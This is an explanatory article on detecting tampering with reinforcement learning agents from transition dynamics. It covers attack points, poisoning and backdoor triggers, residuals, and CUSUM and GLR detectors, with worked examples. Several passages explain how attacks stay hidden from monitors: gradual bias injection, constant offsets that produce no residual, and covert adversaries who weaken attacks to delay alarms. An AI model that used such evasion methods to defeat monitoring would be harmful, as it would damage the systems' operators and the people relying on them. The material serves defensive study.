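# Why tampering with a reinforcement learning agent's environment or training data can be detected: inconsistencies with the transition dynamics

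## Reinforcement learning and the places where it can be tampered with

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. Engineers use the method to train robots, driving software, game players and controllers for power grids. At every step the agent takes an action, then receives a description of the new situation and a number, the reward, that scores the result. An attacker can make the agent fail, or teach it to misbehave later, by changing any of these signals, the environment itself, or the records from which the agent learns.

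Such interference often leaves a trace, because environments follow rules (physical ones, for a robot) and altered data may contain events that those rules exclude or make unlikely. A defender's ability to use these traces depends on what they can record and how well they know the rules.

### One step of the loop

One example is a small cart on a rail. A sensor reads its position in centimetres, and a motor can push it one centimetre forward or back, or leave it where it is. A charging dock stands at 50 cm. The wheels sometimes slip, so a forward command moves the cart with probability 0.9 and leaves it in place with probability 0.1. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the cart reaches the dock, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step.

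This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of such problems. It consists of a set of states s (here, positions), a set of actions a, the transition dynamics P(s'|s,a), a reward function and a discount factor γ. The transition dynamics give the probability of moving to each state s' after taking action a in state s. For the cart, P(41|40, forward) = 0.9 and P(40|40, forward) = 0.1. The discount factor, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

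The word "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and, given those, on nothing earlier. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. If the cart were heavy enough to coast, the state would need to include its speed as well as its position.

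The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. The value function V(s) is the discounted sum of future rewards that the agent can expect from state s if it keeps to its policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which r is the reward for the transition:

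V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) [r + γV(s')]

Suppose the cart always drives forward and γ is 0.9. At 49 cm, one centimetre short of the dock, the equation is V(49) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × V(49), so V(49) is about 0.99. At 40 cm the value is only about 0.35, because the reward is at least ten steps away. Almost all reinforcement learning algorithms estimate such values from experience, so a false reward or a false next state in the data can change the estimated values and therefore the policy.

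A real agent seldom observes the true state directly. It receives an observation, such as a sensor reading, which may be partial or wrong. A partially observable MDP represents the state and the observation separately. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the general model for its survey of attacks.

At the start of one step, the cart stands at 40 cm and the sensor reports 40. The policy outputs "forward", the motor turns, and the cart rolls to 41 cm. The sensor reports 41, code outside the agent computes a reward of 0, and the log gains the line (40, forward, 0, 41). An attacker can tamper with any of these stages.

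### Five points of attack

The table shows the same step repeated under different conditions. Each log line lists the first reading, the command, the reward and the second reading.

| What happens | True position | Line in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The cart moves normally | 40 → 41 | 40, forward, 0, 41 |
| The wheels slip; no attacker | 40 → 40 | 40, forward, 0, 40 |
| An attacker freezes the sensor reading | 40 → 41 | 40, forward, 0, 40 |
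| An attacker swaps the command for "stay" on its way to the motor | 40 → 40 | 40, forward, 0, 40 |
| An attacker greases the rail | 40 → 40 | 40, forward, 0, 40 |
| An attacker changes the reward | 40 → 41 | 40, forward, 1, 41 |
| An attacker edits the stored record | 40 → 41 | 40, back, 1, 41 |

Three different attacks and an ordinary slip produce the same line, so a defender who has only that line needs more steps or another source of information to tell them apart.

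An attacker can tamper with what the agent observes. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019), an early attempt to classify attacks by the part of the MDP they affect, names some practical ways to do this, such as putting malware in the software that processes camera images or interfering with the wireless link between a robot and its computer. The usual formal model was introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). In its "state-adversarial" MDP, the adversary shows the agent a false state ν(s) in place of the true state s. The agent acts on ν(s), while the environment transitions from s. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) points out that an ordinary partially observable MDP cannot represent this, because its observation probabilities are fixed,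 and here they depend on the adversary's strategy.

The false reading does not move the cart. It affects the rest of the run only if it changes what the agent does next, and Schott and colleagues use this point to distinguish attacks on observations from attacks on dynamics. The defender still has the true commands, the false readings, and data from any other sensors the attacker could not reach. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) criticises earlier attack research for assuming control of the whole observation, when attackers of real robots can often manipulate only part of it. If the attacker froze the cart's position sensor but did not tamper with a counter on its wheels, the counter would quickly expose the false reading.

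**The commanded action.** An attacker can replace the policy's command before it reaches the motor. Xiao and colleagues mention a compromised actuator and a weak Bluetooth link as possible routes. The action the environment receives (the executed action) then differs from the one the agent chose (the commanded action). Logs usually record only the commanded action. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) likewise presents a detector that takes the commanded action as input, even when a faulty actuator has done something else.

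Better records include both the command and what the robot did. The robot demonstrations in *Beyond State-as-Action* (2026) pair each joint command with the measured joint positions, and *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026) combines camera footage with the robot's execution logs to distinguish the commands issued from the actions performed. In the second paper's tests on a Unitree G1 humanoid, 855 commands reached the robot but could not take effect because it was in the wrong state, for example sitting when told to walk.

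That mismatch arose without an attacker, as smaller ones do. *HWAM* (2026) compared commanded joint angles with the angles measured just afterwards. The average difference was 4.42 degrees on a mobile humanoid and 0.65 degrees on a stationary two-armed robot, and some of it remained even while the commands stayed nearly constant. On two physical robot arms, *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) measured gaps between command and execution equal to 32.9% and 35.0% of the size of the command. Delay can also cause a mismatch without an attack. *Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) replayed identical command sequences with deliveries up to three steps late to measure how far the applied actions drifted from the commands. So a mismatch on its own is weak evidence of an attack, and the defender has to know how large the mismatch normally is on that machine.

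An attacker can change the physical dynamics of the environment. Xiao and colleagues give the examples of altering a road surface and shifting the distribution of a robot's mass. Even one altered transition affects everything that follows, because it puts the agent in a different state. If the attacker does nothing else, the sensor readings are accurate and the motor receives the commands the agent sent, so the defender sees the full effect of the change but not its cause.

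The distinction between this attack and the previous one depends partly on what counts as the environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* puts a robot's motors, linkages and sensors in the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. Schott and colleagues likewise count any perturbation of the action, the current state or the next state as an alteration of the transition function. For a defender who logs only commands, a hijacked motor and a greased rail are the same kind of event, because both change the probabilities of the next state given the command.

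Reward tampering matters only during training, because a policy that has stopped learning does not use the reward. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that many simulators, including the widely used MuJoCo and PyBullet, only take in actions and return states, and the user's own code computes the reward. A dishonest developer of such a simulator has no direct access to the reward. A defender who knows the reward rule and trusts the logged states can recompute every reward, which would expose the cart's false reward of 1 at 41 cm. Without the rule, the defender cannot check the reward this way.

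Many agents learn from a buffer of past transitions, which an attacker can edit. Rathbun and colleagues call this an "outer-loop" attack and contrast it with an "inner-loop" attack, in which the attacker interferes while the agent is interacting with the environment. An outer-loop attacker can see how a trajectory turned out before choosing what to change, while an inner-loop attacker has to decide on each change without knowing what comes next. However, an outer-loop attack often requires malware with access to the training machine's memory.

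Editing an old record leaves the neighbouring lines unchanged, while live interference with actions or dynamics changes where the agent goes from then on. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detectors of abnormal conditions, therefore edits false observations into stored runs but runs action and dynamics faults live. A defender who kept an untouched copy of the log can find the edits by comparing the two versions. Without that copy, the defender can only check whether each line is consistent with the others.

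Some attackers bypass all five points and tamper with the policy itself. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists policies as a target alongside environments, observations, rewards and actions, and *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes planting harmful behaviour in a network that has already finished training. Checking the transition dynamics does not detect this kind of tampering, because the environment responds normally to the corrupted agent's bad commands and every transition in the log is genuine.

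### Attacks on a deployed agent and attacks during training

The timing of an attack determines how long the harm lasts and what data the defender has for comparison. In a deployment-time attack, the agent's policy is already fixed. Once the attacker stops tampering with the cart's sensor, the policy is as good as before, although the cart may already be somewhere it should not be. A training-time attack changes the policy, so the damage remains after the attack ends. The defender of a deployed agent may have clean runs from earlier, but during training such runs may not exist, particularly if the attacker supplied the simulator.

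In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data or the training environment to change what the agent learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, also counts direct manipulation of a model during training as poisoning. Some poisoning only makes the agent worse at its task, which ordinary testing may reveal.

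A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that an attacker plants, usually through poisoning, and that stays dormant until a particular input pattern, the trigger, appears. This makes it harder to find by testing. The cart might dock correctly a thousand times, then reverse at full power when its sensor outputs a particular sequence of positions. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) illustrates two forms of trigger, a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of an image and a series of actions over four consecutive steps. Rathbun and colleagues formally define the attacker's two aims, which are that the policy should take the attacker's chosen action in triggered states and earn about as much as a clean policy in all others. They also limit the share of training states that contain the trigger, since a smaller share is harder to notice.

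According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. A defender can therefore look for tampering twice, once when the poisoned data arrives and again when the trigger appears. However, *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes backdoors in competitive games that an opponent triggers with a sequence of moves. Those moves are legal, so there is no falsified reading or altered transition to detect at that moment.

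### Why defenders want an alarm

The main alternative to detection is a policy that keeps working under attack. Adversarial training aims to produce one by exposing the agent during learning to the worst disturbances from a chosen set. This set is difficult to choose because a policy that must cope with every conceivable environment cannot exploit the regularities of any of them. Schott and colleagues note that, in the extreme, such a policy chooses all actions with equal probability. Robustness therefore has to be limited to disturbances of an anticipated kind and size, and an attacker may go beyond them.

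An alarm addresses part of the remaining problem. A typical detector scores each step and raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold, which its designers set using clean runs. The agent can then "defer, intervene, or revert to a safe controller", as Mittag and colleagues put it. If the task doesn't require an action at every moment, the agent can also skip the suspect observation and wait for the next. In training, the equivalent is to set suspicious records aside before the agent learns from them.

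The usefulness of detecting tampering depends heavily on what the system can do after an alarm. The cart can stop, losing some time if the alarm was false, but a drone cannot stop in the same way. If the drone switches to a backup controller that reads the same frozen sensor, that controller will steer by the same false position.

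## What an inconsistency with the dynamics is

Recorded data are inconsistent with the transition dynamics when the real environment could not have produced them, or would produce them only very rarely. The cart's log can contain four kinds of inconsistency, which differ in how many lines a defender must read to find them and how well the defender must know the dynamics.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

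An impossible transition is the clearest kind of inconsistency. The line (40, forward, 0, 45) cannot be genuine, because the motor moves the cart by at most one centimetre per step, so P(45|40, forward) = 0. One such line shows that something is wrong with the sensor, the cart or the log. In *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) designed attacks that replace an agent's commands while staying hard to detect. They had to prevent the attacker from causing any transition that is impossible under the normal dynamics, a condition they note is easy to meet when random disturbances affect the state. With enough noise, almost any next state has some small probability, so strictly impossible transitions exist mainly in games and other systems with discrete states.

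An improbable transition is one that the dynamics allow but seldom produce. The cart slips on one forward command in ten, so a single slip is weak evidence of tampering. Three slips in a row look more suspicious because their probability is 0.001, but a defender should expect about ten such runs in 10,000 forward commands even without an attacker. How strongly a rare transition suggests tampering therefore depends on how many transitions the defender has observed.

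Sometimes every transition is ordinary and only the frequencies are wrong. Suppose grease on the rail raises the slip rate from 10% to 30%. In 100 forward commands, the defender expects about 10 slips, give or take 3, but finds about 30. That total is good evidence of a change, although no single transition is. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives a minimal example that uses starting states instead of transitions. The environment starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the attacker always reports the other one. Both reports are normal, but the agent now receives them in the proportions 2/3 and 1/3, which a defender can notice only over many runs.

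A structural mismatch is a disagreement between two records that should describe the same state. The cart's log stores most positions twice, as the second reading on one line and the first reading on the next. If (40, forward, 0, 41) comes just before (43, forward, 0, 44), each line is consistent with the dynamics, but the cart cannot have been at 41 and 43 at the same moment. A defender can find this mismatch without knowing P. Careless edits to stored data leave such mismatches, but live tampering usually does not, because the logging software copies the same false reading into both lines. The defender then needs a second record from another source, such as the counter on the cart's wheels.

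### Unusual states and unusual actions

A reading can look normal on its own and still be inconsistent with the one before it. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a state as "valid" if some policy could reach it, "realistic" if it lies within a set distance of a valid state, and "history-aligned" if the valid state closest to it has a nonzero probability given the agent's policy and last few observations. If the cart's sensor reports 40 cm and then 12 cm, the second reading is valid, because the cart can be at 12 cm, but it is not history-aligned.

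History alignment is weaker than dynamics consistency because it rules out only impossible sequences. The greased cart slips on 30% of its commands but stays history-aligned at every step.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) drew a related distinction earlier in control engineering. Their paper, *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, compares "static" monitors, which check each moment's measurements separately, with "dynamic" monitors, which also use a model of how the system evolves to relate measurements from different times. They prove that, in the linear systems they study, static monitors cannot detect any attack that affects the dynamics, and an attacker can easily falsify measurements without alerting a static monitor. Hiding from a dynamic monitor is much harder, though sometimes possible.

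OOD-RL-Bench, a benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, illustrates the difference with two faults in a simulated lunar lander. The "regime switch" moves all the readings into an unfamiliar range. A detector that only estimates how common each state is reached an AUROC of 0.997 on this fault. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random tampered case above a random clean one; 0.5 is chance.) The "observation delay" replaces each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier and leaves the recorded actions unchanged. The best detector for this fault, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, reached only 0.697. Two consecutive late readings are also two consecutive genuine states, so only the recorded action is wrong in the transition.

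States can also be unfamiliar without being inconsistent with the dynamics. If someone sets the cart down on a stretch of rail where it has never been, every position is unfamiliar, but each later move follows the usual rule. In their work on transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues point out that detectors based on transitions miss this case, so they built a separate score for unfamiliar combinations of state and action.

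Policy consistency means that the agent's actions are the ones its policy would normally choose. Suppose a cart that always drives forward logs (40, back, 0, 39). The action is abnormal for that policy, but the transition is what the dynamics predict for a "back" command.

For attacks on commands, Russo and Proutiere show the separation algebraically. A defender who wants to know whether an attack is under way can compare the probability of the latest state s' and action a' under attack with their probability under normal conditions. The policy contributes the same factor to both, so it cancels:

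[π(a'|s') P_attack(s'|s,a)] / [π(a'|s') P(s'|s,a)] = P_attack(s'|s,a) / P(s'|s,a)

What remains depends only on the previous state, the commanded action and the next state.

A detector that ignores actions loses this separation, because it learns only how the state usually moves under the usual policy. If a cart drives forward half the time and back half the time, such a detector accepts both 41 and 39 after 40, so it misses a swapped command. Ignoring actions matters little when the state nearly determines the action. Mittag and colleagues found that leaving the action out of their transition detector lowered its average AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.949, which is consistent with their test policies being almost deterministic.

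Some defences combine the two kinds of check. In *Recover Triggered States*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) protect agents that may carry a backdoor. Their defence uses a model of the dynamics to predict each state, then measures the distance between the prediction and the state the agent receives. They reason that a trigger breaks the continuity of the dynamics. This distance is hard to interpret for camera images, so they suggest giving the policy both the predicted and the received image and comparing the actions it chooses.

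### The residual

The distance that Chen and colleagues measure is the size of a residual, which is the difference between the observed next state and the one a dynamics model predicts:

residual = observed s' − predicted s'

The idea comes from fault detection in engineering. As *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) explains, an estimator forecasts how the system would evolve without faults, and a residual larger than expected suggests a possible fault. A large residual isn't enough on its own, because the normal dynamics can also produce one. For example, when the cart at 40 cm receives a forward command, its average next position is 40.9 cm. A move to 41 cm gives a residual of 0.1 cm, while a slip, which is also part of the normal dynamics, gives −0.9 cm.

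Mittag and colleagues make the same point about learned models. A large residual may mean an abnormal transition, but it can also mean that the normal dynamics have several likely outcomes, or that the model is too simple to predict them. A defender therefore has to compare each residual with those from clean data.

### A worked example

Consider a system whose state x is a single number, such as the difference between the temperature in a room and the temperature outside. The action a is the setting of a heater. At each step the room loses a tenth of its extra warmth and the heater adds some:

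x' = 0.9x + 0.1a + noise

The noise is Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The defender knows this formula and logs the readings and the commands. Without tampering, the residual equals the noise and rarely falls outside ±0.03.

Suppose an attacker adds 0.05 to one reading. The defender expected the true value plus noise, so the residual is 0.05 on average, or five standard deviations. At the next step the reading is correct again, but the prediction starts from the false one and is too high by 0.9 × 0.05, so the residual is −0.045 on average. The agent may respond to the false reading with an unusual command, but this does not affect the residual, because the prediction takes that command into account.

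If the attacker adds 0.05 to every reading from then on, the residual is again 0.05 at the first false reading. After that, the reading is too high by 0.05 and the prediction by 0.045, which leaves a residual of 0.005 at each step, half the noise's standard deviation. Each of these later transitions is plausible on its own, so detecting the tampering from them requires averaging their residuals.

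An attacker who instead adds 0.05 to each command on its way to the heater changes the next state by 0.1 × 0.05, so the residual is 0.005 at every step, including the first. After the shifted sensor's first jump, the two attacks leave the same average residual. The defender can tell that the readings no longer follow the formula but not whether the sensor or the heater is responsible.

Changing the reward does not affect the state residual. When Mittag and colleagues altered only the rewards, the scores of their detectors, none of which take rewards as input, stayed identical. A detector that used rewards reached AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.96 as the alteration grew. Rewards also do little to expose the other attacks if the agent computes them from the tampered data. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent's reward depends on its own observations, so a false observation produces a matching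 false reward. Russo and Proutiere assume that the victim calculates the reward from the command it gave, so the reward does not reveal that a different action took place.

The shifted sensor has a lasting effect on the residuals only because the room loses heat. In a perfectly insulated room, x' = x + 0.1a plus the same noise. The first false reading would still give an expected residual of 0.05, but after that the reading and the prediction would both be too high by exactly 0.05, so the expected residual would be zero.

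| Tampering | Expected residuals, x' = 0.9x + 0.1a | Expected residuals, x' = x + 0.1a |
|---|---|---|
| One reading raised by 0.05 | 0.05, then −0.045 | 0.05, then −0.05 |
| All later readings raised by 0.05 | 0.05, then 0.005 per step | 0.05, then 0 |
| Each executed action raised by 0.05 | 0.005 per step | 0.005 per step |
| Rewards altered | 0 | 0 |

If the shift in the insulated room began before the log did, the log lacks even the first trace of it. The false readings are then the same as those an accurate sensor would give in a room that started 0.05 warmer. This is the general form of an undetectable attack in linear systems. A companion paper on the design of monitors, also titled *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012), defines a set of attacks as undetectable if the system under attack can produce the same output as an unattacked system with a different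 initial state. Trying unusual heater settings would not help the defender, because the shifted readings would still respond correctly to every setting. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove a broader version of this result, in which a monitor that injects test signals is no more powerful than a passive dynamic monitor against an attacker who knows the whole system.

*Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) analyses how knowing something about the initial state can help a defender detect attacks. If the defender knows the initial state completely, only attacks that leave the sensor output unchanged remain undetectable. A thermometer reading taken before the attacker arrived would therefore expose the constant shift.

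The cart is like the insulated room, because its moves do not depend on its position. If its position sensor reads 5 cm too high from the beginning, every line of the log still fits the dynamics. The wheel counter would quickly reveal a frozen sensor, but it cannot reveal this error because it measures only movement. The error can be detected at the dock, where the cart arrives with a reading of 55 instead of 50, but only if a separate switch registers the arrival. Software that relies on the position sensor would end the run at a reading of 50, with the cart still 5 cm short.

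### Small changes and hidden changes

Much of the research on attacks assumes that a small perturbation is hidden. In their survey, Schott and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "slight, undetectable data alterations" and give the usual formal limit, ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε, where x' is the altered input and ε is the attacker's budget. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) assumes that each false state is within a small distance of the true one, partly so that the attacker avoids detection. The convention comes from image classification. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that researchers in that field use a limit on pixel changes as a stand-in for being invisible to the eye.

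In the heated room, a change of 0.05 is small by this standard. If the heater's settings run from −1 to 1 (it can also cool), x stays in roughly the same range, and the change is 2.5% of it. The altered reading is an ordinary temperature, but the residual when the change first appears is five standard deviations. Noise alone would produce a residual that large less than once in a million steps. Adding the same 0.05 to the heater's command produces a residual of only half a standard deviation per step. In the insulated room, a shift that was there from the start produces no residual, even if it is ten times larger.

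A constant bias is harder to detect at first if the attacker introduces it gradually. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) describes an attacker who does this with a filter that moves the bias a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to its final value at each step. If this fraction is a tenth, the first reading in the heated room is off by only 0.005, and so is the first residual. The residual then stays at exactly 0.005 as the bias builds up to 0.05, so there is no initial jump and the trace is the same as the one the altered command produces. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) finds that gradual injection multiplies the detectability of such an attack at its onset by the square of the injection rate, which here reduces it by a factor of 100, but doesn't change its detectability in the long run.

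Russo and Proutiere give two general objections to limits on the size of a perturbation. First, detectability depends on the victim's detection method. A limit on distance makes most sense if the victim has a reference signal and measures distance from it the same way the attacker does, but often the victim has no such signal or the attacker does not know the measure. Second, these limits ignore the dynamics of the process. They tested this in a simulated inventory problem by comparing two attacks, one limited in how far it could change each order and the other in how much statistical evidence it produced. The two reduced the victim's performance by similar amounts, but the second took about three times as long to detect.

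Experiments on observation attacks support this. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran earlier attacks, all with a limit on the size of each change, against agents in four simulated control tasks. A detector based on a dynamics model, set to a 3% false-positive rate, caught them almost every time. Ten volunteers who had seen how the systems normally moved watched videos of two of the tasks and also identified most of the attacked runs as suspicious. These results are for the larger of the two size limits the researchers considered, so they are better evidence that a size limit does not hide an attack than that very small attacks are easy to see.

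Even a change of limited size can be visible within a single image. Sun and colleagues show the view from a simulated car after a standard attack that could change each pixel by at most 15/255. The noise is obvious, and the pedestrians ahead are still in the same places. Sun and colleagues argue that such attacks often contradict what the agent has already seen, whereas a forged sequence of observations can change the content of the scene and still fit the preceding frames.

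### What has to be true for tampering to be detectable

Tampering is detectable from the dynamics only if it changes something that the defender records. The constant shift in the insulated room and a change to the policy alone cannot be detected this way. Neither can replacing a command with another that has the same effect, although that is usually harmless. Russo and Proutiere prove an upper limit on how much an attack on commands can reduce the value of a policy. The limit is proportional to the largest difference between the next-state probabilities for the commanded and executed actions, so it is zero if the swap never changes those probabilities. But the constant of proportionality is 2γR/(1−γ)², where R is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1 this is 180, so the result does not rule out serious harm from an attack that changes the probabilities only slightly.

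The defender also needs a valid reference, such as a known rule, a second sensor or a model learned from clean data. It must be accurate enough to reveal the change. Chen and colleagues needed about 50,000 clean transitions to train a model whose predictions were within a distance of 4 of the true state in their test environment. The model's error could hide a trigger that moved the state by less than this. The reference must also remain correct. If the room's insulation deteriorates, the old formula will produce residuals every day, even without an attacker.

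Detection also depends on what the attacker knows. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its method detects an attacker who intercepts the agent's signals, with high probability and without false alarms, but only if the agent has an information advantage over the attacker. An attacker who knows the dynamics as well as the defender does may be able to produce false data that are consistent with them.

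Finally, the defender must see enough steps before the harm occurs. The guarantee in *Fundamental Limits* covers attacks that begin before or after monitoring does, and attacks that switch on and off. However, it holds as the number of steps goes to infinity, so a defender can't use it to predict how long detection will take. In Mittag and colleagues' lunar lander tests, the best detector for altered dynamics had an AUROC of 0.927, but its alarm came on average 297 steps after the change, when only 334 steps remained in the run. They had set its threshold at the highest score seen in clean validation data, which kept false alarms rare but delayed detection.

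In the heated room, averaging the residuals over 36 steps makes a steady offset of 0.005 stand out from the noise by three standard deviations. A controller that acts ten times a second takes about four seconds to complete those steps. That is soon enough to protect a room from overheating, but a car at motorway speed travels more than 100 metres in that time.

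## How much evidence each step gives a detector

Averaging 36 residuals exposes the altered heater commands only if the defender knows when to start averaging. In practice, the defender has to decide after every step whether an attack has begun. Statisticians treat this as a choice between the hypothesis H0, that the data come from the normal dynamics, and the hypothesis H1, that they come from altered ones.

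### Two hypotheses and two kinds of error

A false alarm is a decision for H1 when H0 is true, and a miss is a decision for H0 when H1 is true. For a given amount of data, a defender can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under H1 divided by their probability under H0. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, raising the alarm when this ratio exceeds a threshold gives the fewest misses for any chosen rate of false alarms. Detectors normally use the logarithm of the ratio, because the logarithms from successive steps add up.

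On the cart's rail, grease raises the slip rate from 10% to 30%. A slip is three times as likely with grease, so each slip adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 to the log-likelihood ratio. A successful move is a little less likely with grease and adds ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25. Three slips add 3.3, and about 13 successful moves would cancel them.

If the rail really is greased, the average step adds 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.154. This average is the KL divergence of the altered distribution P₁ from the normal one P₀:

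D(P₁‖P₀) = Σ_x P₁(x) ln[P₁(x)/P₀(x)]

The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. On a clean rail, each step lowers the evidence by an average of 0.116 nats, which is the divergence in the other direction, D(P₀‖P₁). The evidence therefore drifts down before an attack and up once the attack has begun.

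KL divergence also limits what any test can achieve, however clever. Franzmeyer and colleagues use a standard inequality, in which α is the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of a miss:

α ln[α/(1−β)] + (1−α) ln[(1−α)/β] ≤ D(P₀‖P₁)

Here the divergence is the total over all the data. For 5% false alarms and 5% misses, the left side is 2.65 nats. In the heated room, the altered heater command shifts each residual by half a standard deviation. The divergence between two Gaussians with equal spread is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, so each step contributes 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats. The inequality therefore requires at least 22 steps for those error rates, and the best test needs 44. Some attacks on observations aim for zero divergence, where no test does better than guessing.

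If the defender holds the false-alarm probability fixed, the probability of missing an attack falls exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate equal to the KL divergence. This result is the Chernoff–Stein lemma, which *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) relies on. At 0.125 nats per step, the probability of a miss eventually shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every eight steps.

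### A change that begins at an unknown time

A monitor that tests after every step, indefinitely, will eventually raise a false alarm. The useful measures are then the mean time between false alarms, T, and the mean delay between the start of an attack and the alarm. The defender chooses an acceptable T and tries to shorten the delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of this field's history, warns that wanting speed often leads to being "trigger-happy".

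The simplest monitor checks each residual on its own. It loses information because it ignores all earlier residuals, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. In the heated room, a defender who wants an average of T = 1,000 steps between false alarms has to set the threshold at 3.09 standard deviations. With the altered heater command, a residual exceeds that threshold about once in 208 steps.

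CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running score instead. After each step it adds the new log-likelihood ratio ℓ and replaces any negative total with zero:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ_n)

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold h. For the heater attack, ℓ = 0.5z − 0.125, where z is the residual in standard deviations of the noise. These six residuals are an invented example:

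| Step | Residual | Evidence ℓ | Score W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 2 | −0.011 | −0.675 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.075 | 0.750 |
| 5 | −0.002 | −0.225 | 0.525 |
| 6 | 0.021 | 0.925 | 1.450 |

Without the reset at step 2, a long period without an attack would build up a large negative score, and evidence of a later attack would have to cancel all of it before the detector could raise an alarm. The reset also means the detector doesn't need to know when the attack began, because at every step W equals the total evidence since the starting point that makes that total largest.

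Xie and colleagues show one run in which the mean of a signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. The change can't be seen in a plot of the data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects it 60 observations later, but with a threshold of 1 it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

When T is large, the shortest delay any rule can achieve is about ln(T)/D, where D is the divergence D(P₁‖P₀), and CUSUM achieves it. This delay is an average over what happens after the attack starts, given the least favourable starting time and preceding data. For the heated room with T = 1,000, the formula gives 6.9/0.125, or about 55 steps.

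That figure is only the leading term, and for this example it is too high. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analyse two finer approximations:

T ≈ (e^h − h − 1)/D(P₀‖P₁)

delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^−h)/D(P₁‖P₀)

These approximations leave out how far the score overshoots the threshold. Ramtin and colleagues prove that they become exact as the change shrinks, if the overshoot vanishes too. For the heated room, the approximations give h ≈ 4.9 and a delay of about 31 steps, roughly a seventh of the single-residual monitor's delay. They also give an average delay nearer 230 observations for the threshold used in the run above, which suggests that the 60-observation delay in that run was lucky.

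At ten steps a second, T = 1,000 means a false alarm every 100 seconds, which is too often for practical use. One false alarm a day requires T = 864,000, which raises the delay from 31 steps to about 85 by the finer formulas. The delay less than triples when false alarms become 864 times rarer, because it grows only with the logarithm of T.

Raising T makes false alarms rarer with little added delay only if the attack stays the same size. Ramtin and colleagues study an adversary who knows T and weakens the attack as T rises. If the adversary keeps T times the divergence roughly constant, the delay grows in proportion to T. With T = 864,000 and a divergence of 1/T, the average delay in the heated room is about 400,000 steps, or 11 hours, so alarms come only about twice as often during the attack as without one.

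Such an attack does very little at each step but continues for a long time. If the harm is the extra heat, the weak attack adds about 14 times as much before the alarm as the original attack. Ramtin and colleagues prove a general version of this for harm that grows more slowly than the divergence does. A defender can therefore mostly rely on the logarithm to limit the harm from a sudden crash, but not from slow waste.

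### When the defender does not know the attack

CUSUM needs a specific H1. In the heated room, the rule above assumes a shift of +0.5 standard deviations. If the real shift is +0.25, the average evidence per step is 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.125 = 0, and the score no longer rises on average. If the attacker cools the room instead, the evidence is strongly negative and the monitor can barely detect the attack. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes the same weakness in general terms: an attacker who knows the defender's H1 can choose a different one that keeps the score from rising on average.

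The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates the attack from the data. For each possible starting time, it finds the altered distribution that best fits the data since then and computes the log-likelihood ratio for that distribution. It then keeps the largest result. For a constant shift in the heated room, the best-fitting shift is the average residual. If n residuals average m standard deviations, the score is nm²/2, so forty residuals averaging either 0.5 or −0.5 standard deviations score 5.

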